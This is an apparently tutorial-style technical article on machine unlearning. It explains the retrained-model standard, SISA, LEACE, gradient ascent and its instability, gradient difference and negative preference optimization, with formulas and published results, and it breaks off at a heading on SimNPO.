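# Machine unlearning by gradient ascent and least-squares concept erasure

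## What it would mean to remove training data from a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. One technique, gradient ascent, changes the model's weights by running the training step backwards on chosen data. Another, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), leaves the weights alone and edits the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, so that a simple classifier can no longer read a chosen property from them. Researchers use the word "remove" in several senses, and whether either technique removes anything depends on which sense is meant.

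### Weights, loss and representations

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The calculation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

Training sets the weights. It begins from random values, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain, and then repeats one small step many times over. The training program draws an example and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the right answer. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. Finally it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

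w ← w − η ∇L(w)

In this step of gradient descent, w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small constant.

For most current language models, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "My cat likes playing with the ball." Given everything but the last word, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "ball". The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

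Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the text's representation at that layer. A linear classifier is one of the simplest tools for predicting a property of the text from its representation. It multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If we treat representations as points in space, the classifier is a flat boundary that might separate nouns from verbs.

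The first demands for removal came from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on the data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that this interpretation is still debated. Copyright complaints are narrower in one respect, because copyright protects the wording of a text, whereas revealing a personal fact can violate privacy however it is worded. More recently, developers have wanted to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

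### The retrained model as the standard

Removing a training example from a model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because the example isn't stored in any one place in the weights. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the earlier steps, so an example used early in training affects every later step. Bourtoule and colleagues knew of no method that could measure a single example's effect on the weights of a deep network.

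The obvious way to remove training data from a model is to delete the examples from the dataset and train again from scratch. The examples to be removed are called the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Some papers call this model the oracle or the gold standard.

A model can meet this standard and still get examples from the forget set right, because a model retrained without them can generalize from similar ones. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a memorization score that Feldman proposed in 2020. The score is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example is in its training data, minus the probability when only that example is left out. A photograph of a cat labeled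 "chair" scores high, because no model would produce that label without having seen it, while an ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero. If the forget set contains only ordinary photographs of cats, the original model may already meet the standard without any change.

Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, because the starting values and the order of the examples vary at random. So to judge unlearning against retraining, we have to compare the probability distribution of models that the unlearning procedure might produce with the distribution that retraining without the removed data might produce. Unlearning is exact when the two distributions are identical.

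Approximate unlearning allows a gap between them and puts a number on it. Let R be any region of the space of possible weights. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every such region,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. In words: whatever kind of model one cares to describe, neither procedure produces it much more often than the other does. The factor e^ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ in proportion, and δ is a small extra allowance on top. Take ε = 0.1, which makes the factor about 1.105, and δ = 0.01. If retraining lands in some region 20% of the time, unlearning must land there between 17.2% and 23.1% of the time. With both numbers at zero, the definition becomes that of exact unlearning.

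The form comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's record. It can also be read as a limit on how well anyone can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Suppose someone is given a model that is equally likely to have come from retraining or unlearning, and has to guess which. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) adapts a theorem from the privacy literature to this setting. The theorem implies that, at the values above, the guess will be wrong at least 47% of the time, however much computing power is used.

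Researchers can seldom make such a strong guarantee for deep networks. For most approximate methods, theory does not give the values of ε and δ, and estimating them takes many training runs. Proofs of the bound, called certified removal, exist mainly for simpler models. For language models, researchers usually rely on benchmark scores instead, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes.

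### Exact unlearning by sharded training

Exact unlearning does not always require retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a scheme called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which prepares for deletion requests in advance:

1. Split the training data into separate shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train one model per shard, with no exchange of information between them.
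3. Within each shard, add the data slice by slice, and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, let the models vote.
5. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, go back to the copy saved before that slice came in, and retrain that one model from there without the example.

The result is exact because the example was not used to train the other models or the saved copy. The voting rule must also be independent of the training data, or it would need unlearning too.

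With S shards and R slices, the best-case speed-up for a single request is a factor of (R + 1)S/2, or 510 for the 20 shards and 50 slices in the paper's experiments. The speed-up over several requests was far smaller, since different requests hit different shards. On Purchase, a simple classification dataset, SISA handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on SVHN, a set of house-number images, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. A model trained on a twentieth of a hard dataset learns it poorly, and voting makes up only part of the loss. Starting each model from an already trained one reduced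 the loss to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

SISA also needs storage for all the saved copies, and it loses its advantage when the forget set includes data from every shard. A more basic obstacle for today's language models is that the developer has to train this way from the beginning. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B afterwards. This is why most work on language models uses methods that modify the finished weights.

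### Three targets

So far, "removal" has meant removing the influence of particular training examples, but researchers also use the word for two other goals. A hypothetical case shows how the goals differ. A firm trains a model to screen job applications, using past applications and a newspaper archive, and one applicant withdraws her consent.

If someone wants the influence of her application removed from a model, a model retrained without the application is exactly the right standard. But suppose the application mentioned that she once sued an employer, and newspapers covered the case. The retrained model can still output that fact, because it may appear in many other training documents.

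A model that never trained on the data to be removed can still reproduce what it contained, sometimes even when the training data included no other copy of the fact. On TOFU, a standard benchmark of questions about fictitious people, the usual reference point is a model that never trained on the forget set. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a considerable portion of this model's responses still contained the target knowledge, probably because the forgotten profiles resemble the retained ones. In a case involving copyright, the image generator CommonCanvas trained only on openly licensed pictures but can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because people had put personal photographs from places like Disney World under open licenses.

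Or she may want the model to lose the fact of the lawsuit, wherever it came from. The forget set is then only a sample of what must be removed, and the right comparison is a model that never trained on any text containing the fact. Triantafillou and colleagues propose in their position paper to keep the word "unlearning" for this goal and to call the removal of given examples "untraining". This broader goal is difficult partly because someone has to decide what belongs to the subject. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman from an image model should include photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Removing the fact also does not guarantee that the influence of the given examples is gone. The screening model might be unable to produce anything about the lawsuit yet still predict the rest of her application suspiciously well, which is the kind of signal researchers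 use to infer that a text was in the training data.

The firm may worry that the model sorts applicants by gender, and want representations that don't reveal any applicant's gender. LEACE is designed for this. It takes a set of representations, each with a concept label (here, the recorded gender), and edits them so that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. According to *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, the method works "without finetuning or inspecting" the model's parameters. The weights therefore still contain the influence of her application after the edit, including the information about the lawsuit. Retraining without her application would not have hidden gender either, because the model can learn it from all the other applications.

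All three goals are often called unlearning. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), for example, lists LEACE under "concept-level" unlearning, together with methods for making a model forget Harry Potter. Both kinds of method generalize beyond single examples, but LEACE's guarantee concerns a chosen class of classifiers, and meeting it does not require the weights to resemble those of a retrained model. Researchers use gradient ascent for the first two targets, examples and facts, and LEACE for the third, concepts, so a good result for one technique on its own target is not evidence about the other's.

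### Suppression and removal

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the information. For example, an output filter can block every mention of Spiderman without changing the model behind it. Methods that change the weights can also leave the information in place. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a language model as two parts, a backbone that computes the representations and a decoder that turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of information is enough to keep it out of the answers, even though the representations still carry it.

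Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact condition for the information to be gone. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. The true answer is 1948, but suppose there is a second world where it is 1949 and the training data reflect that. Training produces different weights in the two worlds, which is why the model can answer the question. If unlearning has removed the information, the weights still vary by chance between training runs but no longer depend on the true answer, so someone who could inspect all of them could not tell which world they came from.

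In symbols, let Y be the answer, treated as a random quantity, let θ be the weights after training, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely at the outset, the answer is worth one bit. The weights of a model that reliably gets it right contain nearly the whole bit, and after removal they contain none of it.

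Removal means that the weights no longer depend on what the true answer was. Suppression means that the information is harder to get out of the model but is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger mostly found suppression when they tested existing methods. The survey *SoK* (2025) classes gradient ascent among the methods meant for removal, but whether it achieves removal has to be tested by experiment.

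This definition and the retrained-model standard can disagree. Retraining without one of a thousand documents that give the founding year is exact unlearning of that document, but it barely changes the mutual information. Setting every weight to zero meets the definition but not the retrained-model standard, because it removes everything else along with the founding year. The definition doesn't require the model to stay useful, so any test based on it needs a separate check on the retain set. It also covers only facts that cannot be worked out from other knowledge. This excludes skills, as well as conclusions that follow from school chemistry, for example.

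Whether suppressing the data is enough depends on why someone wants it removed. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that stopping verbatim reproduction is often enough for copyright, but that for hazardous knowledge, only equivalence to a model retrained without the data is a meaningful defense. Their reason is that anyone who can download a model's weights can also inspect them and train them further, and suppression gives little protection against that.

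## Gradient ascent: the update, its first results and its instability

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to change a finished model so that it does worse on chosen data. Where ordinary training lowers the loss, ascent raises it, and it uses only the forget set:

training: w ← w − η ∇L(w)

ascent: w ← w + η ∇L_f(w)

Here L_f is the loss on the forget set, w is the weights and η is the learning rate, as before. Existing training code can run ascent with one sign changed. Unlike SISA, the method needs no preparation during the original training, and it doesn't need the retain set.

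Gradient ascent starts from the final weights and computes new gradients at each step, whereas training computed its gradients at the earlier weights. Ascent therefore does not retrace the path that training took, although people often describe it as undoing training.

### One step in a language model

Suppose the forget set contains the invented sentence "Marta Lind lives in Oslo." One ascent step goes like this:

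1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model.
2. At each position the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called that token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Pretend the vocabulary has only three tokens. After "Marta Lind lives in", the model might give "Oslo" a probability of 0.9, "Bergen" 0.08 and "Paris" 0.02.
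3. The loss at that position is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The program adds up the losses at all positions.
4. Working back through the layers, the program computes the gradient of this total for every weight.
5. It then adds η times the gradient to each weight, where training would subtract it.

The new weights make the sentence as a whole slightly less probable. The step acts on every token in it, including ordinary ones such as "lives" and "in".

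### A model with one weight

A much smaller model shows where repeated steps lead. It has a single weight w and predicts w for every data point. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a point is half the squared difference between w and the point. The total loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives w = 4. Retraining without the 10 gives w = 2.

The gradient of the loss on the data point 10 is w − 10, which is −6 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, one step of ascent moves w from 4 to 3.4. The table shows later steps alongside ordinary training on the three retained points from the same start.

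| Step | w under ascent on the 10 | Loss on the 10 under ascent | w under training on 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 18.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 21.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 26.4 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 31.9 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 38.6 | 2.48 |
| 10 | −5.56 | 121 | 2.06 |
| 50 | −694 | 248,000 | 2.00 |

The first step of gradient ascent on the 10 is identical to the first step of gradient descent on the other points, because their gradients cancel exactly at the minimum of the total loss. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) build on this cancellation in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They show that if the loss is quadratic, as it is here, dividing the retain set's gradient by its curvature gives the exact distance to the retrained weights. In the example, the gradient is 6 and the curvature is 3, so w should fall by 2, from 4 to 2, in one step. In a deep network, the curvature is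 a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and calculating it takes too much computation.

The two paths separate after the first step. Training slows as w nears 2, because its gradient shrinks to zero there, while ascent speeds up, because each step multiplies the distance from 10 by 1.1. At step 3, ascent comes within 0.02 of the right answer, w = 2, and keeps going.

The ascent loss does not show when that moment comes. One could stop when the loss on the 10 reaches 32, the retrained model's loss, but finding that number requires the retraining that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. If the original data had been the 10 and six other points with a mean of 3, training would still have given w = 4, and ascent on the 10 would go through the same values, but retraining would give w = 3. The correct stopping point therefore depends on the retained data, which ascent never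 uses.

In a network with many weights, even stopping at the right loss would not be enough to reproduce the retrained model's outputs. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) tuned several gradient-based methods on a digit classifier until the loss on the forget set matched the retrained model's, but the outputs still differed substantially from that model's.

### First tests on image classifiers

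Golatkar and colleagues also ran an early test of ascent on deep networks. They called it "negative gradient", which later papers shorten to NegGrad, and used it as a baseline for their own methods. Their networks classified everyday objects (the CIFAR-10 dataset) or the faces of ten celebrities. One task was to make the network forget a whole class, and the other was to make it forget only a hundred images from a class.

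Gradient ascent appeared to work perfectly for forgetting whole classes. The network got every image of the forgotten celebrity wrong and every retained training image right, and its error on test images was 18.4%, the same as the retrained network's. When the task was to forget a hundred images, the networks still classified all of them correctly after ascent, while the retrained networks misclassified 15.3% of the forgotten faces and 19.3% of the forgotten objects.

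Golatkar and colleagues then trained the networks again on the forgotten data and measured how long the loss took to fall to a fixed level. The network that had seemed to forget a whole class recovered quickly, so they concluded that ascent had removed very little information from the weights. Their own methods added noise to the weights, mostly where it would do little harm to performance on the retained data. Those networks took longer to relearn, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the data, but their error rates on the retained images rose from zero to between 2% and 9%.

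They also warned of a "Streisand effect", in which a clumsy attempt at forgetting makes the forgotten examples stand out. They demonstrated it with a different baseline, training on random labels, but gradient ascent can have the same effect. In the one-weight model, the loss on the 10 reaches 248,000, far higher than it would be in a model trained without the 10, so the loss identifies the 10 as the forgotten example.

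### Jang and colleagues: forgetting passages of text

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) extended unlearning by gradient ascent to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They wanted to meet deletion requests under privacy law with little computation, so they maximized the usual next-token loss on the passages to be forgotten.

Jang and colleagues worked with three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The forget sets came from 15,000 passages of the Pile, each 200 tokens long, that earlier researchers had found fairly easy to extract from the models. For each experiment, Jang and colleagues drew 1, 4, 8, 32 or 128 passages at random and unlearned them all at once. They repeated each experiment with five different draws.

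They used two measures of how much of a passage a model could still reproduce. For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the beginning of the passage, let it continue, and computed the share of ten-token runs in its continuation that also occurred in the real continuation. They averaged this share over every possible cut-off point, from just after the first token to just before the last few. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions where the model's most probable next token is the true one.

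Jang and colleagues also used the two measures to decide when to stop the ascent, since the ascent loss provides no stopping rule. They computed both on 10,000 passages that the model had never trained on, and stopped once the forget set scored no higher on either measure than the average for those passages. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, the thresholds were 5.68% for extraction likelihood and 33.27% for memorization accuracy.

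The table gives their averages for 32 passages, before and after ascent. Benchmark accuracy is the average over nine tests of language, common sense and science, most of them multiple-choice. The dialogue score measures word overlap with human replies in conversation. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss per token on other text from the Pile, so lower is better.

| | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
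|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction likelihood (%) | 30.9 → 1.0 | 67.6 → 1.9 | 70.4 → 1.6 |
| Memorization accuracy (%) | 77.4 → 27.4 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 93.4 → 31.0 |
| Benchmark accuracy (%) | 43.4 → 39.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 52.3 → 51.9 |
| Dialogue score | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
| Perplexity | 17.8 → 577.6 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 10.4 → 17.9 |
| Passes over the forget set | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |

Jang and colleagues concluded from the benchmark scores that ascent caused "little to no degradation" in the larger models. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ascent also took about 3.5 million times less computation than pretraining a model of the same size.

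The other rows are less reassuring. The smallest model was badly damaged, with a perplexity of 578, which means it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 578 equally likely ones. Even the largest model's perplexity rose by about 70%. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent flattens the probabilities without much changing which token comes first. That would explain why benchmark scores barely changed, since the benchmarks mostly test whether the model ranks the right option highest. But flatter probabilities would affect text that the model generates by sampling.

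Averages over nine benchmarks and five draws also hide large variation. After forgetting 32 passages, the 1.3-billion model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, ranged from 50.9% to 67.5% depending on the draw, compared with 57.4% before unlearning. Results also varied with the kind of text forgotten. After ten epochs on eight passages, average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 points for lists of email addresses and by 4.5 points for patent text.

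Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged all three models. In the worst run with the 2.7-billion-parameter model, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 62.2% to 0.4%. When Jang and colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, benchmark accuracy hardly fell. The later groups took only one or two passes each, perhaps because their passages resembled those already forgotten.

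The stopping rule only roughly approximates the retrained model, because it assumes that a model trained without the passage would score on it as it does on the average unseen passage. A software license is much easier to predict than the average passage, even for a model that has never seen that particular copy, and an unusual text is harder. Memorization accuracy also reached its threshold after extraction likelihood did, and by then extraction likelihood was well below the level for unseen text (1.9% against 5.68% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model). One continuation that Jang and colleagues print as an example of successful forgetting repeats a single sentence about working on an art project, with small variations, until the end.

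Their runs were also very short. Each batch contained the whole forget set, so each pass updated the weights once, and the models in the table received about 11 to 17 updates. Raising the learning rate sped up forgetting but substantially harmed benchmark accuracy.

### Why the steps do not get smaller

What happens in longer runs follows from the form of the loss. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the true next token and p_y its probability. Written in terms of the logits z, this is

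L = log(Σ_k e^{z_k}) − z_y

Differentiating the first term with respect to z_k gives e^{z_k} divided by the sum, which is the probability p_k. The second term adds −1 for the true token only. So the gradient with respect to the logits is

∇_z L = p − e_y

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y is the one-hot target, a list with 1 for the true token and 0 everywhere else.

In the Oslo example, the gradient with respect to the logits is −0.1 for "Oslo", 0.08 for "Bergen" and 0.02 for "Paris". If ascent could change the logits directly, it would lower the one for "Oslo" and raise the other two, "Bergen" most. The gradient on the true token's logit has magnitude 1 − p_y, which grows as the token's probability falls. It is 0.1 when the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.99 at 0.01.

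In ordinary training, the gradient on the logits shrinks as the model becomes sure of the right answer, which keeps the loss well behaved. Under ascent, the gradient is smallest on tokens that the model has memorized and largest on tokens that it has already forgotten or never knew, and it stays large as ascent continues. Once one wrong token has nearly all the probability, each step of size η lowers the true token's logit by about η and raises the wrong token's by about η, so the loss keeps rising by about 2η per step.

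Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, turn this into a proof about the weights. Let m be the largest amount by which any wrong token's logit exceeds the true token's, and let C be the size of the vocabulary. Then

m ≤ L ≤ log(1 + C e^m)

The loss can therefore grow without limit only if m does, and m can grow only if some logits do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, a loss of 20 means that some wrong token's logit exceeds the true token's by at least 9.2.

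The last layer computes the logits as z = Wa, where W is its weight matrix and a is its input representation. If the representations stay bounded, the weights must grow for the logits to grow. If the representations grow instead, the gradient for W grows with them, because it is the product of p − e_y and a, and p − e_y does not shrink. Either the last layer's weights or its gradients must therefore become arbitrarily large.

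Garg and colleagues extend the result to earlier layers, whose gradients are backpropagated through W and so grow with it. This extension needs stronger assumptions, in particular that the layers in between do not shrink the signal to zero. The paper assumes only that these layers pass on some of the signal at every step, so the fraction they pass on could still fall towards zero as W grows. The theorems also describe plain feedforward networks, without the attention layers of a language model. In experiments on language models, though, Garg and colleagues found that weights and gradients grew fastest in the feedforward layers.

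How fast the distance grows depends on the loss. In the one-weight model with squared error, it grew exponentially. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that when ascent is applied to a simple two-class classifier with cross-entropy, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the forgotten examples have little in common. They proposed a modified loss under which the distance grows only logarithmically.

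### How the damage reaches other text

Growing logits would do little harm if they grew only for the forgotten text. But the same weights process every text, and the last layer shows how the effect carries over. One ascent step adds η(p − e_y)aᵀ to W. Now take a different text with representation a′. Its logits change by

η (a · a′)(p − e_y)

where a · a′ is the dot product of the two representations, which is large when they point in similar directions. The other text gets the same push as the forgotten one, scaled by how similar they are. The representation after "Marta Lind lives in" probably resembles the one after "The Norwegian parliament is in", so a step that makes "Oslo" less likely in the first sentence makes it less likely in the second as well. One such step is harmless. But because the force doesn't fade, the effect on the second sentence keeps building up long after the model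 has stopped naming Marta Lind's city. The earlier layers change too, and with them the representations of every text.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, describe two further ways that gradient ascent can damage a model. First, a passage to be forgotten consists largely of common words and phrases that the model needs for other text, and ascent suppresses these along with the private fact. Second, because probabilities must add up to one, the model can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of unrelated tokens, which distorts its predictions more widely.

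Restricting the unlearning to the sensitive words does not fully solve this. Zhou and colleagues tried it with negative preference optimization, a gentler alternative to ascent from Zhang and colleagues, and found that the loss on the common words in the same answers still rose.

### Later tests of the claim of little harm

Later experiments with larger forget sets and longer runs mostly contradict the claim that ascent does little harm. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods for forgetting token sequences significantly degrade the model as iterations continue.

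Zhang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent step by step on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious people. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Before that, its answers on the forget set briefly became more like those of a retrained model. When the task was to forget 1% of the people, this similarity peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

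Garg and colleagues compiled similar scores for forgetting 10% of TOFU. Ascent reduced the general performance score of Phi-1.5, a small language model, from 0.52 to 0.00. This score could exaggerate the damage because it is a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any one of its components does. But the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set also fell, from 0.92 to 0.01. On MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, a model trained on BBC news lost all measured knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep after ascent was applied.

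These results are compatible with the small effect on benchmarks that Jang and colleagues measured. Their larger models forgot 32 passages in about a dozen updates, and the stopping rule ended each run before the growth went far. Forgetting 10% of TOFU, by contrast, involves 400 question-answer pairs. The retained pairs have much the same form, so their representations are likely to be similar and more of each update's effect is likely to carry over to them. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a short, closely monitored run of ascent on a few passages can leave a large model's benchmark scores almost unchanged.

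Adding ordinary training on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference, reduces the damage but does not stop the growth. Garg and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on Phi-1.5 with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix and trains only two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to it. The size of the gradients reached about 100,000. When they passed each entry of the product through a sine function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, the gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. General performance stayed at 0.52, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between the model's answers on the forget set and those of a retrained model. The evidence is weaker for large models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest they tried, the paper gives the test's p-values as 0.42 to 0.48 in one place and 0.85 to 0.92 in another.

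## Loss functions that limit gradient ascent

The simplest repair to gradient ascent is gradient difference, which trains on the retain set while ascending on the forget set. Its loss is

L = L_r − a L_f

where L_r and L_f are the average losses on the retain set and the forget set, and a is a positive number that sets the strength of the ascent. One descent step on this loss subtracts η∇L_r from the weights and adds aη∇L_f.

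The retain term does not guarantee that training stops in the right place. For the one-weight model with data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, the gradient of L is (w − 2) − a(w − 10), which is zero at

w = (2 − 10a)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.1, training converges to w = 1.11, while retraining without the 10 gives w = 2. At a = 1, the gradient is 8 for every w, so the loss has no minimum and w decreases indefinitely. Only a = 0, which is ordinary training on the retain set, gives exactly w = 2.

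The ascent term only adds speed in this example. It matters more in a large network, which can fit the forget set and the retain set at the same time. The retain gradient is then close to zero from the start, so training on the retain set alone would barely change the weights.

With the cross-entropy loss of language models, even a small a may not be safe. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, while the forget loss can rise without limit. If training can raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss, the combined loss has no minimum for any positive a. This fits the experiments of Garg and colleagues, in which the network's weights kept growing under gradient difference.

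Training on the retain set can also undo some of the forgetting. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this depends on the dot product of the retain and forget gradients, because a small descent step on the retain set changes the forget loss by about −η ∇L_r · ∇L_f. The step teaches the model the forget set again if the dot product is positive and helps the forgetting if it is negative. In the one-weight model, the dot product is negative until w falls to 2, so both terms lower w. It is positive below 2, where the retain term opposes the forget term until the two balance at w = 1.11.

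A variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the new one on retained text. KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and is zero only when they agree. The two models start out identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the first step is pure gradient ascent. The penalty also keeps the new model's predictions on retained text close to those of a model that learned from the forget set.

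Choosing between gradient difference and the KL penalty involves a trade-off between forgetting and retaining knowledge. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reprints question-answering scores for MUSE News, the test with BBC articles. With the KL penalty, the score on retained articles was 44.8, against 6.7 for gradient difference and 55.2 for the original model. But the score on the articles to be forgotten was still 50.2, against 27.5 for gradient difference and 33.1 for a retrained model.

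### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes the ascent term itself. They derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Let r be the probability that the new model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. For a preferred answer with ratio r₊ and a rejected answer with ratio r₋, the DPO loss is

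−(1/b) log σ(b log r₊ − b log r₋)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and b is a positive constant. A forget set contains only answers to reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the first term and doubled the result:

L_NPO = −(2/b) log σ(−b log r) = (2/b) log(1 + r^b)

This loss, averaged over the forget set, cannot fall below zero, whereas the loss that plain ascent minimizes has no lower limit. To find its gradient, note that the original model is fixed, so the gradient of log r is the gradient of the new model's log-probability. The chain rule then gives

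∇L_NPO = [2r^b / (1 + r^b)] ∇ log p

where p is the new model's probability for the answer. Since ∇ log p is the gradient that ascent follows downhill, each NPO step is an ascent step multiplied by the weight in brackets. The weight is 1 at the start, where r = 1, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely.

As b goes to 0, r^b goes to 1 for any fixed r, so the weight also goes to 1 and NPO reduces to plain gradient ascent. The table shows the weight for two values of b.

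| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight at b = 0.01 | Weight at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |

The fall in log-probability is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer needs a smaller drop per token to reach the same total. In an answer of 50 tokens, the total falls by 50 when each token drops to 37% of its former probability. For the same fall in an answer of 5 tokens, each token would have to become 22,000 times less likely.

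The shrinking weight also slows NPO. If the underlying ascent gradient has constant size, then once the log-probability has fallen by s, it keeps falling at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−bs). So s grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. With b = 0.1, a fall of 100 takes about 145 times as many steps as a fall of 50. With plain ascent, it takes only twice as many.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance grows logarithmically under NPO for a two-class classifier with at least as many input dimensions as forgotten examples. The theorem's upper and lower limits on the distance both keep rising, so NPO slows the divergence but never stops it.

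The one-weight model behaves in the same way. If we treat its squared error as the log-probability of a normal distribution with variance 1, NPO with b = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1 passes the correct value of 2 just after the fourth step and reaches about −1.3 by step 50, compared with −694 for gradient ascent. NPO's weight depends on the original model and the forget set, and neither determines where retraining would have ended.

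### Tests of NPO

Zhang and colleagues first tried NPO on synthetic data, with 200 points to forget and 1,000 to retain. Ascent, gradient difference and NPO all came close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, ascent and gradient difference then kept moving away from the retrained model, while NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and leveled off.

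They then ran tests on the same Llama 2 model and TOFU benchmark they had used to test ascent. TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 authors. Their main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set. They counted any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed this threshold. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while largely preserving general performance. The model unlearned with this method gave fluent but incorrect answers about the forgotten authors.

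The retain loss protected other knowledge and also affected forget quality, which improved as the loss's weight rose from 0 to 2 and fell between 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which is roughly what retraining would do. With retain weights of 5 and 12, forget quality passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with general performance above 0.55. With the standard weight, forget quality at 50% was only about 0.001.

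These results partly depend on having the retrained model, because the main comparison shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. A high p-value also means only that the test found no difference. The choice of epoch matters less for NPO, however, because its forget quality levels off after a few epochs.

### SimNPO

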